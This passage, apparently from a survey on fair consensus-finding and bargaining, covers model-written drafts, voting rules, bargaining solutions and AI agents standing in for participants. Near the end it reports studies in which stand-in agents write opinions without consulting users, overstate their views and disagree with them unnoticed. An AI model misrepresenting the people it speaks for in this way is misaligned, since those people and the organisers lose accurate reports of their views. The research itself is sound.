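| Veto-based rule, choosing from 20 statements | 0.001 | 0.001 |
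| Model told only the topic | 0.010 | 0.278 |
| Model given the 20 statements | 0.006 | 0.231 |
| Model given the statements and 20 people's rankings | 0.003 | 0.198 |
| Model given descriptions of the 20 people | 0.003 | 0.107 |
| Statement picked at random | 0.061 | 0.175 |

With conservative voters, the model did worse than a random pick unless it had descriptions of the people. Chooi and colleagues had expected it to do poorly with such voters, because companies train their models to suit the general population. An organiser who asks a chatbot for common ground in an unusual community may therefore get a text that a quarter of its members could fairly reject.

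### Who supplies the drafts

The veto core depends heavily on the source of the drafts. If 1% of a model's drafts insult a minority that makes up 2% of the group, that minority can block all of them. But if half the drafts are insulting, even a minority of 30% can block only about the worst 30% of all drafts, so milder insults remain eligible.

The source of the drafts can even reverse the result. Suppose 100 drafts for the town are ordered from most to least favourable to closing the street. Seventy residents prefer drafts nearer the start of the order, and 30 have the opposite ranking. The 70 can block their 69 least favourite drafts and the 30 can block their 29 least favourite, which leaves the 30th and 31st drafts. If 70 of the drafts favour closure, both remaining drafts do too. If only 20 do, both remaining drafts oppose closure, even though the residents' preferences are the same.

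Clone-proof rules are much less sensitive to this kind of flooding, so organisers face a trade-off. The Schulze rule limits the power of whoever writes the most drafts, but gives minorities no guarantee. The veto core does give minorities a guarantee, but what it guarantees depends on which drafts were selected.

Chooi and colleagues suggest several sources for the drafts. One is a base model, which has not been trained to act as an assistant, since such models seem to be more politically moderate. Another is to pick participants at random and have a model write a draft from each one's point of view, so that the drafts reflect the group's mix of opinion. With a base model, the balance of the drafts depends on the training data. Random selection gives a larger group more drafts as well as more vetoes. Either choice involves a judgment about whose ideas deserve consideration, which the voting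 rule does not settle. Chooi and colleagues say the participants should find the source broadly acceptable.

### Building fairness into each word

Blair and Larson object to having a model write the statements and adding fairness afterwards by a vote, because the model's statements already determine which compromises people can vote on. Their method applies a fairness rule while the text is being written.

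A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the possible texts form a tree that branches at every token. As in their perplexity scores, Blair and Larson let a model stand in for each participant, and they use the probability it gives to a token as a sign of how well the token suits that person. To check that the probabilities respond to the right words, they told a model that it was morning for the user and compared two sentences about what the user was going to eat. The probability changed most where "spaghetti" became "pancakes".

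Their strongest guarantee is for a lottery over complete texts, in which no coalition could do better with its own share of the probability. The lottery maximises the product of the participants' expected satisfaction, a formula also used in bargaining theory. If seven people want only text X and three want only text Y, it gives X a 70% chance and Y a 30% chance, which is the share that the three who want Y are entitled to.

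This is fair before the draw, but afterwards the group has one text, which seven people may detest. Agreeing to a lottery is also different from endorsing its result, so a town could hardly announce text Y as its consensus. The calculation is also an obstacle because it needs the whole tree. Blair and Larson tested it on a tree with three choices at each of four steps, which makes 81 texts. A text of 50 tokens with only two choices at each step has about a thousand trillion versions. Blair and Larson suggest shrinking the tree by choosing whole phrases, but prove that this can discard the texts that everyone would have liked best.

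To produce a single statement, one method searches a tree of possible texts for the one that best suits the least satisfied person. In the paper's main comparison, on three questions from the Habermas Machine's data, this search beat the other methods on the paper's perplexity measure. This version of the method has no guarantee, and the same small model wrote the text and produced the scores. The paper advises groups to treat the output as material for discussion, not as a decision.

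### Several statements instead of one

A group can also stop looking for a single text. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, designed a way to summarise a population's opinions in a short list, or slate, of statements, each of which represents an equal share of the people. It relies on a language model for two tasks, which they call queries. A discriminative query predicts how highly a given person would rate a given statement. A generative query writes a new statement to suit as many people as necessary within a set. For 100 people and five statements, the process works like this:

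1. The model writes the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible.
2. Software matches the statement to the 20 people who would rate it highest, and sets them aside.
3. It repeats both steps with the remaining 80 people, then 60, and so on.

The result satisfies a condition called balanced justified representation. If any 20 people would all rate some possible statement as, say, "excellent", at least one of them is assigned a statement on the slate that they would rate that highly. Just before the software first sets aside one of the 20, all of them are still available, so a statement with 20 "excellent" ratings is possible, and the one the model writes must do at least as well. The person set aside must therefore rate the statement assigned to them at least "excellent".

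This is stronger than the justified representation that Halpern and colleagues studied on Polis, because it covers every statement anyone could write and gives a large group a matching share of the slate. It still guarantees something to only one member of the neglected 20. Fish and colleagues considered a stricter version, in which no such group could find a statement that every member prefers to the one assigned to them, but they proved that sometimes no slate satisfies it.

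The proof also assumes that the model does both tasks perfectly. In tests, GPT-4o's predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. The model was good at writing a statement for people with similar views but bad at finding such people, so the researchers used separate clustering software to find them.

### Five statements about abortion

A later version of the paper reports a trial from August 2024. A hundred US residents, chosen to match the country by gender and vote in the 2020 election, described their views on abortion at length. The process turned these into five statements. Three clearly favoured abortion rights, one was clearly against them, and the fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal access in cases of special hardship.

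A new sample of 100 residents then rated how well each statement captured their view. The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. Fifty-four people said their assigned statement captured their view "exceptionally", and 30 said "excellently". Only one person chose a rating below "well".

These people had not supplied any of the original opinions, so the slate seems to represent more than the people whose opinions it was based on. But this may be mostly due to the language model. When Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4o all the opinions and asked it for five representative statements, 78 people felt excellently or exceptionally represented, only six fewer. Matching people to statements by their actual ratings also helps any slate that covers the main positions. Across all ten statements from both slates, the average rating was between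 "moderately" and "well".

The formal process did outperform GPT-4o on its own guarantee. The researchers looked for the largest group of people who would all have rated the same statement from the other slate at or above some level, and their own statement below it. That group had five people for the process's slate and nine for GPT-4o's. A violation requires 20, so neither slate failed the test, although a statement outside both slates might have exposed a failure.

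For high-stakes decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest a check they call "trust, but verify". Participants would rate one another's statements as well as the slate, and organisers would adopt the slate only if none of those statements revealed a neglected group. The last step would therefore use people's own ratings instead of the model's predictions.

### A word budget

Giving equal shares to a fixed number of statements can misrepresent a group. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite view, a slate with one equally long statement for each side is misleading. A follow-up paper, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), instead limits the slate's total length. With a limit of 100 words, its method would use 90 for the nine and ten for the one, and the number of statements need not be fixed in advance.

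A weaker form of the guarantee still holds when the model makes mistakes. If predicted ratings can be wrong by up to one level, the guarantee weakens by two levels. If the model's statements attract only 80% of the supporters that the best possible statements would, a group must be 25% larger than its fair share to be guaranteed protection.

They tested a working version, PROSE, on patients' reviews of birth control and obesity drugs and on a Polis conversation about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. Its slates were limited to two words per person for the drug reviews and four for Bowling Green. PROSE had the highest average score on all four datasets, although two of its 16 leads over other methods were not statistically significant. Between 5% and 19% of the alternative statements they checked still revealed a neglected group. GPT-4o, which also powers PROSE, scored the slates using different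 instructions. No participants rated them, so the results need confirmation from people.

### When to use one statement and when to use a slate

Aziz and colleagues distinguish between sets of options that people can pick from and sets that apply to everyone in full. At a buffet, each guest needs to find something they like, and dishes they dislike do them no harm. When a university department adopts ten binding guidelines for supervising doctoral students, all ten apply to everyone, so it may matter more that no group gets too many it strongly opposes.

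If the town council wants to know what residents think about the main street, a slate of statements gives a more accurate picture than a single statement because it shows how opinion divides and roughly how many people hold each view. A slate is also likely to be more specific. Suppose two residents each have a precise statement that they would rate 3 and the other would rate 0, and there is a vague statement that both would rate 2. Fish and colleagues' condition requires the two precise statements, while some other fairness conditions would result in vague ones for both residents. In the abortion trial, a single text that everyone could accept would probably have had to leave out the question of when abortion should be legal.

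A single statement is better when people must act on the same text, such as a traffic rule, a letter to the government or the terms of a ceasefire. Officials cannot enforce incompatible rules for one street. Guaranteeing that each group will find something it likes in such a text can even be harmful, because if the groups are polarised, their joint statement might contradict itself.

Some joint texts contain many separate points, and for these Aziz and colleagues extend the veto core. Suppose the town will adopt ten of 20 proposed street rules, and 30 of the 100 residents all rank the same five proposals below the other 15. Under the extended test, the 30 can keep out at least three of those five. A council can meet the test by using a single-winner voting rule that always picks from the veto core, adopting the winner, and repeating the vote on the remaining proposals until it has ten. Checking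 a code that the council has already chosen is harder, which is a problem for residents who want to audit it. Aziz and colleagues proved that no fast method is likely to work in every case.

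## Bargaining when no statement satisfies everyone

In some disputes, there is no statement that everyone would endorse, however well a mediator drafts it. The sides may still prefer any of several deals to no deal. Suppose the town's two opinion groups each send a negotiator to discuss three packages of street rules, and the street stays open to cars if they cannot agree on one. Bargaining theorists try to work out which package the negotiators should choose, without expecting either group to change its values.

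### Nash's solution

The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gave the answer that most later work starts from. Each side puts a number on every possible deal, according to how much it wants that deal. The numbers can only be compared within one side, so a 6 from group A is not necessarily a stronger wish than a 5 from group B. Nash assumed that both sides are rational, bargain equally well and know each other's preferences, and argued that their deal should meet four conditions:

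- No other available deal would be better for both sides.
- Changing the scale of one side's numbers does not change the deal.
- If the situation is the same from both sides, they gain equally.
- If the sides would choose a deal from a long list, they would also choose it from any shorter list that still includes it. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Nash proved that only one solution meets all four. Among the deals that leave neither side worse off than its fallback point, it picks the one with the highest value of

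(A's value − A's fallback) × (B's value − B's fallback)

The table applies this to three packages, X, Y and Z, with invented values.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to group A, value to group B | 10, 2 | 6, 5 | 3, 7 |
| Sum of values | **12** | 11 | 10 |
| Product of gains, fallback (0, 0) | 20 | **30** | 21 |
| Sum, with B's numbers multiplied by ten | 30 | 56 | **73** |
| Product, with B's numbers multiplied by ten | 200 | **300** | 210 |
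| Product of gains, fallback (5, 0) | **10** | 5 | A refuses |

If both fallback points are zero, Y has the highest product and X has the highest sum. Multiplying group B's numbers by ten doesn't change what B wants, but it gives Z the highest sum. Y still has the highest product, so Nash's solution can be used without deciding whether a point for A is worth as much as a point for B.

It also doesn't account for group size, so B's 30 residents count as much as A's 70. Nash also allowed lotteries between deals, and a lottery with an 11-in-12 chance of Y and a 1-in-12 chance of X would make the product very slightly higher. The example leaves lotteries out because the town needs one set of rules.

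### Whether a better fallback should earn a better deal

The last row of the table shows what happens when one side loses less if the talks fail. Suppose a donor will pay for a car-free square nearby if there is no agreement. Group A values the square at 5, and group B is indifferent to it. Group A would now refuse Z and gain only 1 from Y, so X, A's favourite package, has the highest product of the two groups' gains.

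One argument for this is that people will not keep a deal if they could do better without it. That is a good reason to rule out Z, but it does not rule out Y, since both groups would still gain from it. Choosing X over Y requires a further claim, that a fair deal divides what the agreement adds and leaves each side's existing advantages alone. Someone who thinks those advantages are unjust has no reason to accept that claim.

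Threats make the problem worse. Suppose there is no donor, but group A can threaten to boycott the shops if the groups fail to agree, which would take 3 points from group B. The products are then 50 for X, 48 for Y and 30 for Z, so A gets X, its favourite package, without carrying out the boycott.

Nash's solution therefore seems more convincing as a prediction of what equally skilled negotiators would accept than as a standard of fairness. An organiser could calculate it from a fairer fallback point, for example one that leaves out threats, but would then have to persuade the stronger side to keep negotiating.

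### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Nash's fourth condition is the most disputed. Suppose the negotiators have three packages, worth (100, 0), (75, 75) and (0, 100) to groups A and B, and both fallback points are zero. The second package has the largest product, so Nash's solution selects it. If a package worth (100, 70) is then added, B's prospects improve, because B can now get 70 instead of 0 when A gets its full 100. Yet the new package has a product of 7,000 against 5,625, so Nash's solution selects it and B drops from 75 to 70.

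*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) proposes a solution that prevents this. It keeps Nash's other conditions but replaces the fourth with individual monotonicity (Rachmilevitch, *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*). Under this condition, if new options let side A get more at every level of side B's payoff, and the best that B can hope for stays the same, A must not end up worse off.

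Their solution starts from the most that each side could gain without pushing the other below its fallback point. It gives both sides the same share of their respective maximum gains, and makes that share as large as possible. If a short list contains no deal with equal shares, one can choose the deal whose smaller share is largest. In the example, this keeps (75, 75), because the new package would give B only 70% of its maximum. *An axiomatization of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* shows that the solution can also be justified for finite lists of options, under somewhat different conditions.

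The same method selects Y from the first three packages, since Y gives A 60% of its maximum and B 71%. But suppose group A adds a package, W, worth 30 to A and 0.5 to B. Group A's maximum rises from 10 to 30, so Y now gives it only 20%. The method then selects X, which gives A 33% and B 29%. Adding W has moved the outcome in A's favour, even though neither method selects W itself. Nash's solution stays at Y, because W has a product of only 15.

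Rachmilevitch notes that no solution can satisfy both disputed conditions along with the three that Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky share. If either side can add proposals freely, Nash's solution looks safer. If the sides can use lotteries, both solutions give each side at least half of its maximum gain, the average it could expect if a coin toss decided who chose the deal.

### Trading across issues

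Nash's own example shows that two people can both gain from a deal because they value the same things differently. Bill and Jack have nine belongings between them and no money. Bill values Jack's pen at 10 and his own book at 2, while Jack values the pen at 1 and the book at 4. In Nash's solution, Bill gives up the book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets the pen, a toy and a knife. The value of Bill's belongings to him rises from 12 to 24, and that of Jack's to him from 6 to 11, although neither has changed his mind about what anything is worth.

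Groups can trade concessions on policy in the same way. Suppose a weekend closure is worth 6 to group A and −2 to group B, while a car park at the edge of the centre is worth −2 to A and 5 to B. If either group can block a proposal and the council considers the two separately, both fail. Together they are worth 4 to A and 3 to B, so both groups gain when each concedes the issue it cares less about.

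This calculation adds up the values of the separate parts, so it would be wrong if, for instance, the car park attracted so much traffic that it spoiled the closure. It also works only if the groups care most about different things. If both cared only about the closure, neither would have anything to offer the other.

### Sacred values

Trading also assumes that people will make any concession if they get enough in return. But some people treat a value as sacred and refuse to weigh it against money or convenience. In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues asked Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals that required giving up something many of them held sacred, such as land or the right of refugees to return. Some participants read a version that added a material benefit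 for their own side. Others read one in which the opposing side made a symbolic concession over one of its own sacred values.

Among people who held the issue sacred, the material offer increased violent opposition to the deal, while the symbolic concession reduced it. In Nash's theory, adding a benefit to a deal should never make the side that receives it like the deal less. These participants may have thought the other side was trying to buy them. Because the survey described hypothetical deals, the results do not show what leaders would do in a real negotiation. They are still good evidence that a larger payment can make agreement harder.

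A program that represents a sacred value as a very large number will wrongly treat a big enough payment as a solution. It would be better to rule out deals that violate the value and ask what acknowledgement each side wants from the other. However, a negotiator might call an ordinary preference sacred to avoid compromising on it.

### Bargaining in random pairs

Negotiations become much harder to manage as more people join. Fain, Goel and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice*, proposed having people bargain two at a time:

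1. One person's favourite outcome becomes the first fallback point.
2. Software picks two people at random, and they try to agree on something they both prefer.
3. Whatever they agree on becomes the fallback point for the next random pair. If they fail to agree, the old one remains.
4. After a set number of rounds, the latest outcome becomes the group's decision.

Suppose the outcome is a list of yes-or-no decisions, and everyone wants as many of them as possible to match their own answers. If each pair of people reaches Nash's solution and breaks ties by staying as close as possible to the fallback point, they get what they want on the issues where they agree and keep the fallback decision on the others.

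Fain and colleagues counted the mismatches between the final list and everyone's answers, and compared this total with the lowest possible total. They proved that after many rounds the total averages at most 1.208 times the minimum. This ratio falls below 1.22 within nine rounds, which need at most about 20 people regardless of population size.

The town is close to the worst case. If a share f of people hold the minority view on an issue, that view wins in the long run with probability

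f² / (f² + (1 − f)²)

If 30 of 100 residents hold the minority view, it has about a 16% chance of being chosen. Choosing the majority view would disappoint 30 residents, and choosing the minority view would disappoint 70. The average number disappointed is therefore about 36.2, or 1.207 times the minimum of 30.

Simpler methods can do worse. Any method that can only choose someone's existing favourite can do about twice as badly as the best outcome, and one that stops after a single bargain can do 1.316 times as badly. The 1.208 guarantee applies to lists of yes-or-no decisions, points on a line and some other structured sets of options. For more general sets, Fain and colleagues could guarantee only a factor of three.

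These mathematical results assume that people always bargain as Nash described, but a real pair might quarrel, or one person might defer to the other. The model also assumes that everyone agrees on how much each issue matters, so it leaves out trades like the one between the closure and the car park. And a minority can lose on most of the issues it cares about even when the total number of mismatches is low.

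### Coalitions around a proposal

Another approach looks for the proposal that the most people prefer to the status quo. *United for Change* (Elkind, Grossi and colleagues, 2020) models people and proposals as points in a space, where a person supports any proposal closer to their own position than the status quo is. People form coalitions around proposals and will move to a larger coalition if they prefer its proposal to the status quo, even if they like it less than their current coalition's proposal. The process succeeds if it finds a proposal with the most support possible and gathers all its supporters in one coalition.

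When all the proposals lie on a line, it is enough for whole coalitions to join others. With more dimensions, people may have to leave two coalitions and meet at a new proposal, and sometimes even that fails. Here is one of the paper's constructions, adapted to the town:

| Resident | Wants | Currently supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Car park | Car park |
| 2 | Weekend closure | Weekend closure |
| 3 | Weekend closure and car park | Weekend closure |
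| 4 | Bus lane | Bus lane |
| 5 | Bus lane and car park | Bus lane |

Building only the car park has the most potential support, because residents 1, 3 and 5 all prefer it to the status quo. But residents 3 and 5 each already belong to a coalition of two. If only one of them joined resident 1, the new coalition would also have two members, so neither has a reason to move first. The three-member coalition forms only if both move at once. With more yes-or-no issues, more coalitions may have to coordinate.

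*AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) uses a language model to mediate between coalitions that support different texts. The software measures how far apart the texts are in meaning, picks two coalitions and proposes a text between their positions, giving more weight to the larger coalition. Members decide whether to switch to the new text, and the process stops once a majority supports one text. In some versions, people occasionally accept a text they like less than the status quo.

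In simulations, the process reached a majority-supported text that improved on the status quo. This is encouraging for joint drafting, but the simulated mediator knew everyone's ideal text, which real participants may not have worked out or may not want to reveal. A majority is also a weaker goal than agreement between both sides, since group A in the town could form a winning coalition without anyone from group B.

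### The cheapest set of opinion changes

Minimum-cost consensus models approach the problem from the other direction. They take a required level of agreement as given, and calculate the smallest changes of opinion that would produce it. According to García-Zamora, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Relationship between the distance consensus and the consensus degree*, Ben-Arieh and Easton introduced the idea in 2007. If person i holds opinion oᵢ, and moving that person by one unit costs cᵢ, the model chooses new opinions xᵢ that minimise

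c₁|x₁ − o₁| + … + cₙ|xₙ − oₙ|

while keeping everyone within a distance ε of the group's opinion, which is a weighted average of the new ones.

The three councillors in the earlier example want to close the street for zero, two and seven days a week. Suppose their final positions must all be within one day of the average of those positions, and moving anyone by one day costs 1. The lowest-cost solution is one, two and three days, at a total cost of 5. The group's opinion is then two days, and the third councillor makes four-fifths of the concessions. If that councillor becomes more stubborn and costs three times as much to move, the lowest-cost solution becomes five, six and seven days, at a total cost of 9, and the group's opinion rises to six days.

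The model therefore assumes that opinions can change, that the difficulty of changing each one is known, and that this difficulty is a good reason to move one person rather than another. But the formula treats a councillor who is hard to persuade the same way whether the issue affects them deeply, they have better evidence, or they refuse to listen.

*OWA Operators in Large-Scale Group Decision-Making* (García-Zamora, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes systems that recommend changes, which experts can accept or reject, from automatic ones that adjust the experts' opinions without asking them. Automatic adjustment is useful for studying how different weights affect a simulated group. In a real decision, the adjusted opinions could easily be mistaken for actual agreement, but they would only show what people might agree to, and someone would still have to ask them.

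### Why people may misstate their views

All these methods rely on people to report what they want, and people can sometimes do better by misreporting it. In the first example, group A could get X instead of Y by claiming to have an alternative worth 5 when it has none. Nash rules this out by assuming that each side knows the other's preferences, but a mediator who hears from each side in private may be unable to check such claims.

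Averages are especially easy to manipulate. The three councillors' honest answers average three days, but if the one who wants two days says zero, the average falls to 2.3. The same tactic would work on the barycentre in the model by Koundouri and colleagues, who assume that participants act in good faith.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Opinion Manipulation in Multiplex Networks*, modelled what happens when everyone exaggerates. Their examples include a city council that reads comments from an online portal, a public meeting and a mailing list, and treats them as one body of opinion. Each person wants the overall average to be close to their own view, but pays a cost for misreporting it. In equilibrium, people multiply the distance between their true view and the final average by

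1 + (influence on that channel / cost of misreporting there)

Someone with an influence of 0.1 and a cost of 0.2 reports a view 1.5 times as far from the average as their real one, so the council would see more polarisation than there really is. The average may still be about right, because exaggerations in opposite directions can cancel out. It becomes biased when the people who can move it most easily also tend to hold views on one side of it. If the council reads several channels, each person usually has less influence, but adding a channel where people can exaggerate anonymously may make things worse.

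The median is much harder to manipulate. The councillors' median is two days, and the one who wants seven cannot raise it by naming a higher number, nor can the one who wants zero lower it. Either could move it only by naming a number on the other side of the median, which would push it further from what they want. This holds only if the councillors' preferences are single-peaked.

*The Limits of Tolerance* (Miller, 2026) discusses a similar rule for ranges. If three people would accept one to six days, two to three days, and four to five days, the median lower limit is two and the median upper limit is five, so the group's range is two to five days. If preferences satisfy a suitable version of single-peakedness, nobody gains by misreporting their range.

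When issues are linked, taking the median opinion on each can give an inconsistent result. In an example from *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026), three experts estimate a country's number of workers, output per worker and total output. Each expert's figures are consistent, but the median number of workers times the median output per worker is €2,756 billion, while the median estimate of total output is €2,900 billion. Dietrich and List proved that when three or more issues constrain one another in this way, no rule can simultaneously accept every consistent set of opinions, always give a consistent result, treat people equally, be neutral between competing views and prevent manipulation.

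The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, sets a similar limit on ranked voting. Suppose a rule always picks one winner, lets people rank the options in any order, and gives at least three options a chance of winning. Unless one person dictates the result, someone will sometimes do better by submitting a false ranking. In the nine-person election in the first section, A won with four first-place votes, against three for C and two for B. The two people who ranked B first preferred C to A, so they could have made C win by ranking it first. The theorem also applies to the Schulze rule with a fixed way of breaking ties, although the situations in which a false ranking helps are different.

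The theorem shows that opportunities for manipulation exist, but not how often people use them. Dietrich and List point out that this depends on how much people know about others' views and how much they care about being truthful. Coordinated rating of Community Notes suggests that some people do use them. Organisers can make manipulation harder by hiding everyone's answers until the vote closes. Negotiators can't keep as much secret, because they need to learn what the other side wants before they can find a trade.

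## Letting AI agents speak for participants

These methods all take up people's time, and few people can spare it for every decision that affects them. *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (Low and Duys, 2026) gives the example of a committee that decides on a rent increase without most of the tenants present. An AI agent that had learned a tenant's views could take part in the tenant's place.

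An AI agent standing in for a participant might predict how that person would vote, or write what they would have contributed. Organisers could also use many agents to simulate a whole assembly and forecast what the public would conclude. An agent can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the others, so its performance on each needs its own evidence.

### Predicting a person's vote

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) uses data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers chose between pairs of policies drawn from 67 in the two main candidates' programmes, which make 2,211 possible pairs, far more than anyone would answer. Language models trained on some of the choices predicted others more accurately than a rule assuming that everyone prefers the policies of the candidate on their side of politics. Adding the models' predictions to the answers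 of a random sample of voters also improved the estimate of overall opinion. The models were small and date from 2024 or earlier, but the rule they were compared with is a weak baseline.

Accuracy figures for stand-ins can be misleading. In the town, 75 of the 100 residents accept permanent weekend closures, so a program that answered "acceptable" for everyone would be right 75% of the time without using any information about individual residents. It would misreport all 25 who object, so a useful stand-in has to do better.

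*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for 1,052 US adults. Each person completed surveys and an interview of about two hours with an AI. In the paper's updated version, Claude Opus 5.5 then predicted their answers to other survey questions.

| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
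| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| The person's demographics | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers, compared two weeks apart | 79.5% |

Predictions based on someone's age, gender, race and other demographics were barely more accurate than guessing the most common answer. Using the interview and survey together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of that guess and how consistently people repeated their own answers.

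*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reports less encouraging results. In all four of its datasets, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using a language model's predictions. In one dataset, people had answered the same questions twice, which made it possible to separate lasting differences between people from random variation. Most of the lasting differences were specific to a question, and the model recovered only about a tenth of these, though it recovered about a quarter on questions about policies. Longer profiles, newer models and extra training still left most of these question-specific differences unrecovered. Park and colleagues may have had better results because their interviews and surveys covered subjects close to the questions they were predicting.

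Errors like these can cancel out in a total but still harm a minority. Suppose 30 of the town's 100 residents oppose a plan, and the stand-ins for 10 of them vote with the majority. Under the proportional veto core, the opponents' share of blocking power would fall from 30% to 20%.

### Writing a person's contribution

People can make the same point in different words, so a stand-in that writes does not have to match its user's text. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, judge it by the outcome instead. They compare

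expected payoff when the person takes part − expected payoff when the stand-in does

and look for the largest gap across the decision procedures and measures of payoff they are considering. A shopkeeper might write that lorries can't get through after ten, while the stand-in writes that morning deliveries must continue. If both lead the mediator to an equally good statement, the stand-in has done its job. Comparing only the texts could also miss small errors that build up over several rounds.

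They tried this on the Habermas Machine's data, for the step in which people criticise a draft. They trained two versions of the language model Chinchilla on 1,332 group discussions to write these critiques. For each critique, the model received the draft, the person's opinion on the question, and what that person had written about other questions. This earlier writing helped much more than demographics did.

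In one published example, a participant supported a wealth tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model reproduced both points. Without the training, its output cast doubt on the need for any wealth tax, reversing the person's position.

In 330 discussions among people whose data the models had not seen, the trained stand-ins caused little or no loss of payoff, even when they replaced everyone's critiques. The untrained ones caused a significant loss. These payoffs were estimates from a reward model, and no participant judged the results. When a second language model was used to compare the final statements, the choice of stand-in for a single person made little difference. Jarrett and colleagues think this is because the mediator tends to disregard unusual critiques. A stand-in could therefore pass a test based on outcomes partly because the mediator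 would have disregarded the person's own critique anyway.

The stand-ins also saved people only part of the work, since everyone had already written an opinion on the question. Jarrett and colleagues intend the stand-ins for testing decision procedures in simulation and do not propose replacing people in real decisions.

### Habermolt

*Habermolt* describes a public platform that goes further and lets agents take part while their users are away. By May 2026 it had 159 agents and had held 140 deliberations. It works like this:

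1. An agent interviews its user and stores what it learns in a written memory.
2. At intervals that the user sets, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those for which it judges its memory sufficient. It writes a short opinion without consulting the user.
3. Agents can propose consensus statements, and each agent ranks all the proposals. The Schulze rule picks the winner. When someone adds a proposal, software places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents reconsider.
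4. Users can edit the memory, opinions and rankings at any time, and the software recalculates the result. A weekly email shows them something their agent did that may have misrepresented them.

The interview can influence the view it is meant to record. Low and Duys describe a deliberation on banning social media for under-15s. A parent will lean towards a ban if their agent asks about children's mental health, and against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

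Agents tended to write similar opinions when they worked from memory alone, without a fresh interview. *Habermolt* measured how close in meaning the opinions in each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 is the closest possible match. The average was 0.745 for 766 opinions written from memory and 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions.

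However, only 33 opinions followed an interview, and users chose whether to be interviewed, so those who were may already have had more distinctive views. Diversity is also only an indirect sign of accuracy, because the users of a small platform might really agree with one another.

*Habermolt* also compared ten ways of producing a final statement across ten deliberations. Two small language models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, judged how well each statement represented the agents and how easily a policymaker could act on it. The table compares the platform's own method with a single model that read all the opinions and was instructed to be specific.

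| Measure | Judge | Agents' proposals and rankings | One model, told to be specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of agents it represented better than a plain summary did | OpenAI | 62% | 26% |
| | Anthropic | 93% | 87% |
| Usefulness to a policymaker (1 to 5) | OpenAI | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| | Anthropic | 1.5 | 2.9 |

Both judges' assessments showed a trade-off between usefulness and representativeness, but they differed on its size. The Anthropic model judged the specific statement much more useful and only slightly less representative. Asking the users themselves might show how large the trade-off is.

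### Whether users notice mistakes

The platform relies on users to correct their agents, but only eight of the 91 users whose platform-run agents had submitted opinions revised an opinion. Correcting an agent's memory also doesn't change its earlier opinions in other deliberations. When users did object, it was often because the agent had overstated their view. One user changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Low and Duys think people have little reason to check an agent when the deliberation won't change anything, so users might be more careful if a real decision were at stake.

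Users who do check their agents may still miss problems. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) helped 12 people in the UK build agents to represent them on household energy. The participants corrected their agents' descriptions of them and tested the agents on sample questions. Ten of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented them well.

Fell then gave the people and their agents new questions and compared the answers. Some agents matched their users closely, while others disagreed with them on almost everything. The agents' answers were more alike than the people's, and no agent chose a neutral answer, although some people did. Whenever an agent and its user took opposite sides on a proposal to slow down car charging when renewable power was scarce, the agent was in favour. No user could have spotted this pattern from their own agent alone. Some people had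 also changed their minds after reading their agent's answer, which makes agreement between the two harder to interpret. The study had only 12 participants, so it cannot show how common these problems are, but it does show that users can be satisfied with agents that don't represent them accurately.

### Simulating a whole assembly

Flechtner tested whether groups of AI agents deliberate as people do, in 1,980 sessions on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. Each session had five agents, and the sessions used 11 combinations of leading models from late 2025, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. The agents answered a survey, discussed the topic for two rounds and answered the survey again. Flechtner left out the discussion in a third of the sessions to measure how much the answers would change without it.

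| Measure | AI groups | Human groups |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion quality (0 to 4) | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Gain in the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) | 0.029 | 0.099 |
| Average distance between members' views at the start | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Change in that distance | +0.3 | −1.2 |

(The AI figures for DRI and distance come from sessions where the agents had detailed instructions on how to deliberate.)

The agents gave reasons and were respectful, so their discussions scored about as well as those at a European deliberative poll. But their preferences became only slightly more consistent with their reasons. The largest gain was on a local question about a bridge, while the DRI fell on Swiss health care and on begging in Uppsala, Sweden. With only 12 topics, the results for individual topics are uncertain.

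The agents' views started about a third as diverse as the people's. The agents moved slightly apart during the discussion while the people moved closer together, but the agents' views were still much more alike at the end, so they had little disagreement to resolve. This similarity came partly from the study's design, since all the agents in a group had the same instructions and most groups used a single model. Even so, groups that mixed models started with a diversity of about 9.5, only half the human figure.

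Flechtner therefore gave the agents different viewpoints, based on clusters of real participants' survey answers. In 60 sessions, starting diversity rose to 27.7, well above the human level, but the DRI did not improve. The agents came to agree more about the considerations but not the policies, while in the human assemblies agreement rose more on the policies. This small pilot, with three topics and two models, suggests that a lack of variety is not the only problem.

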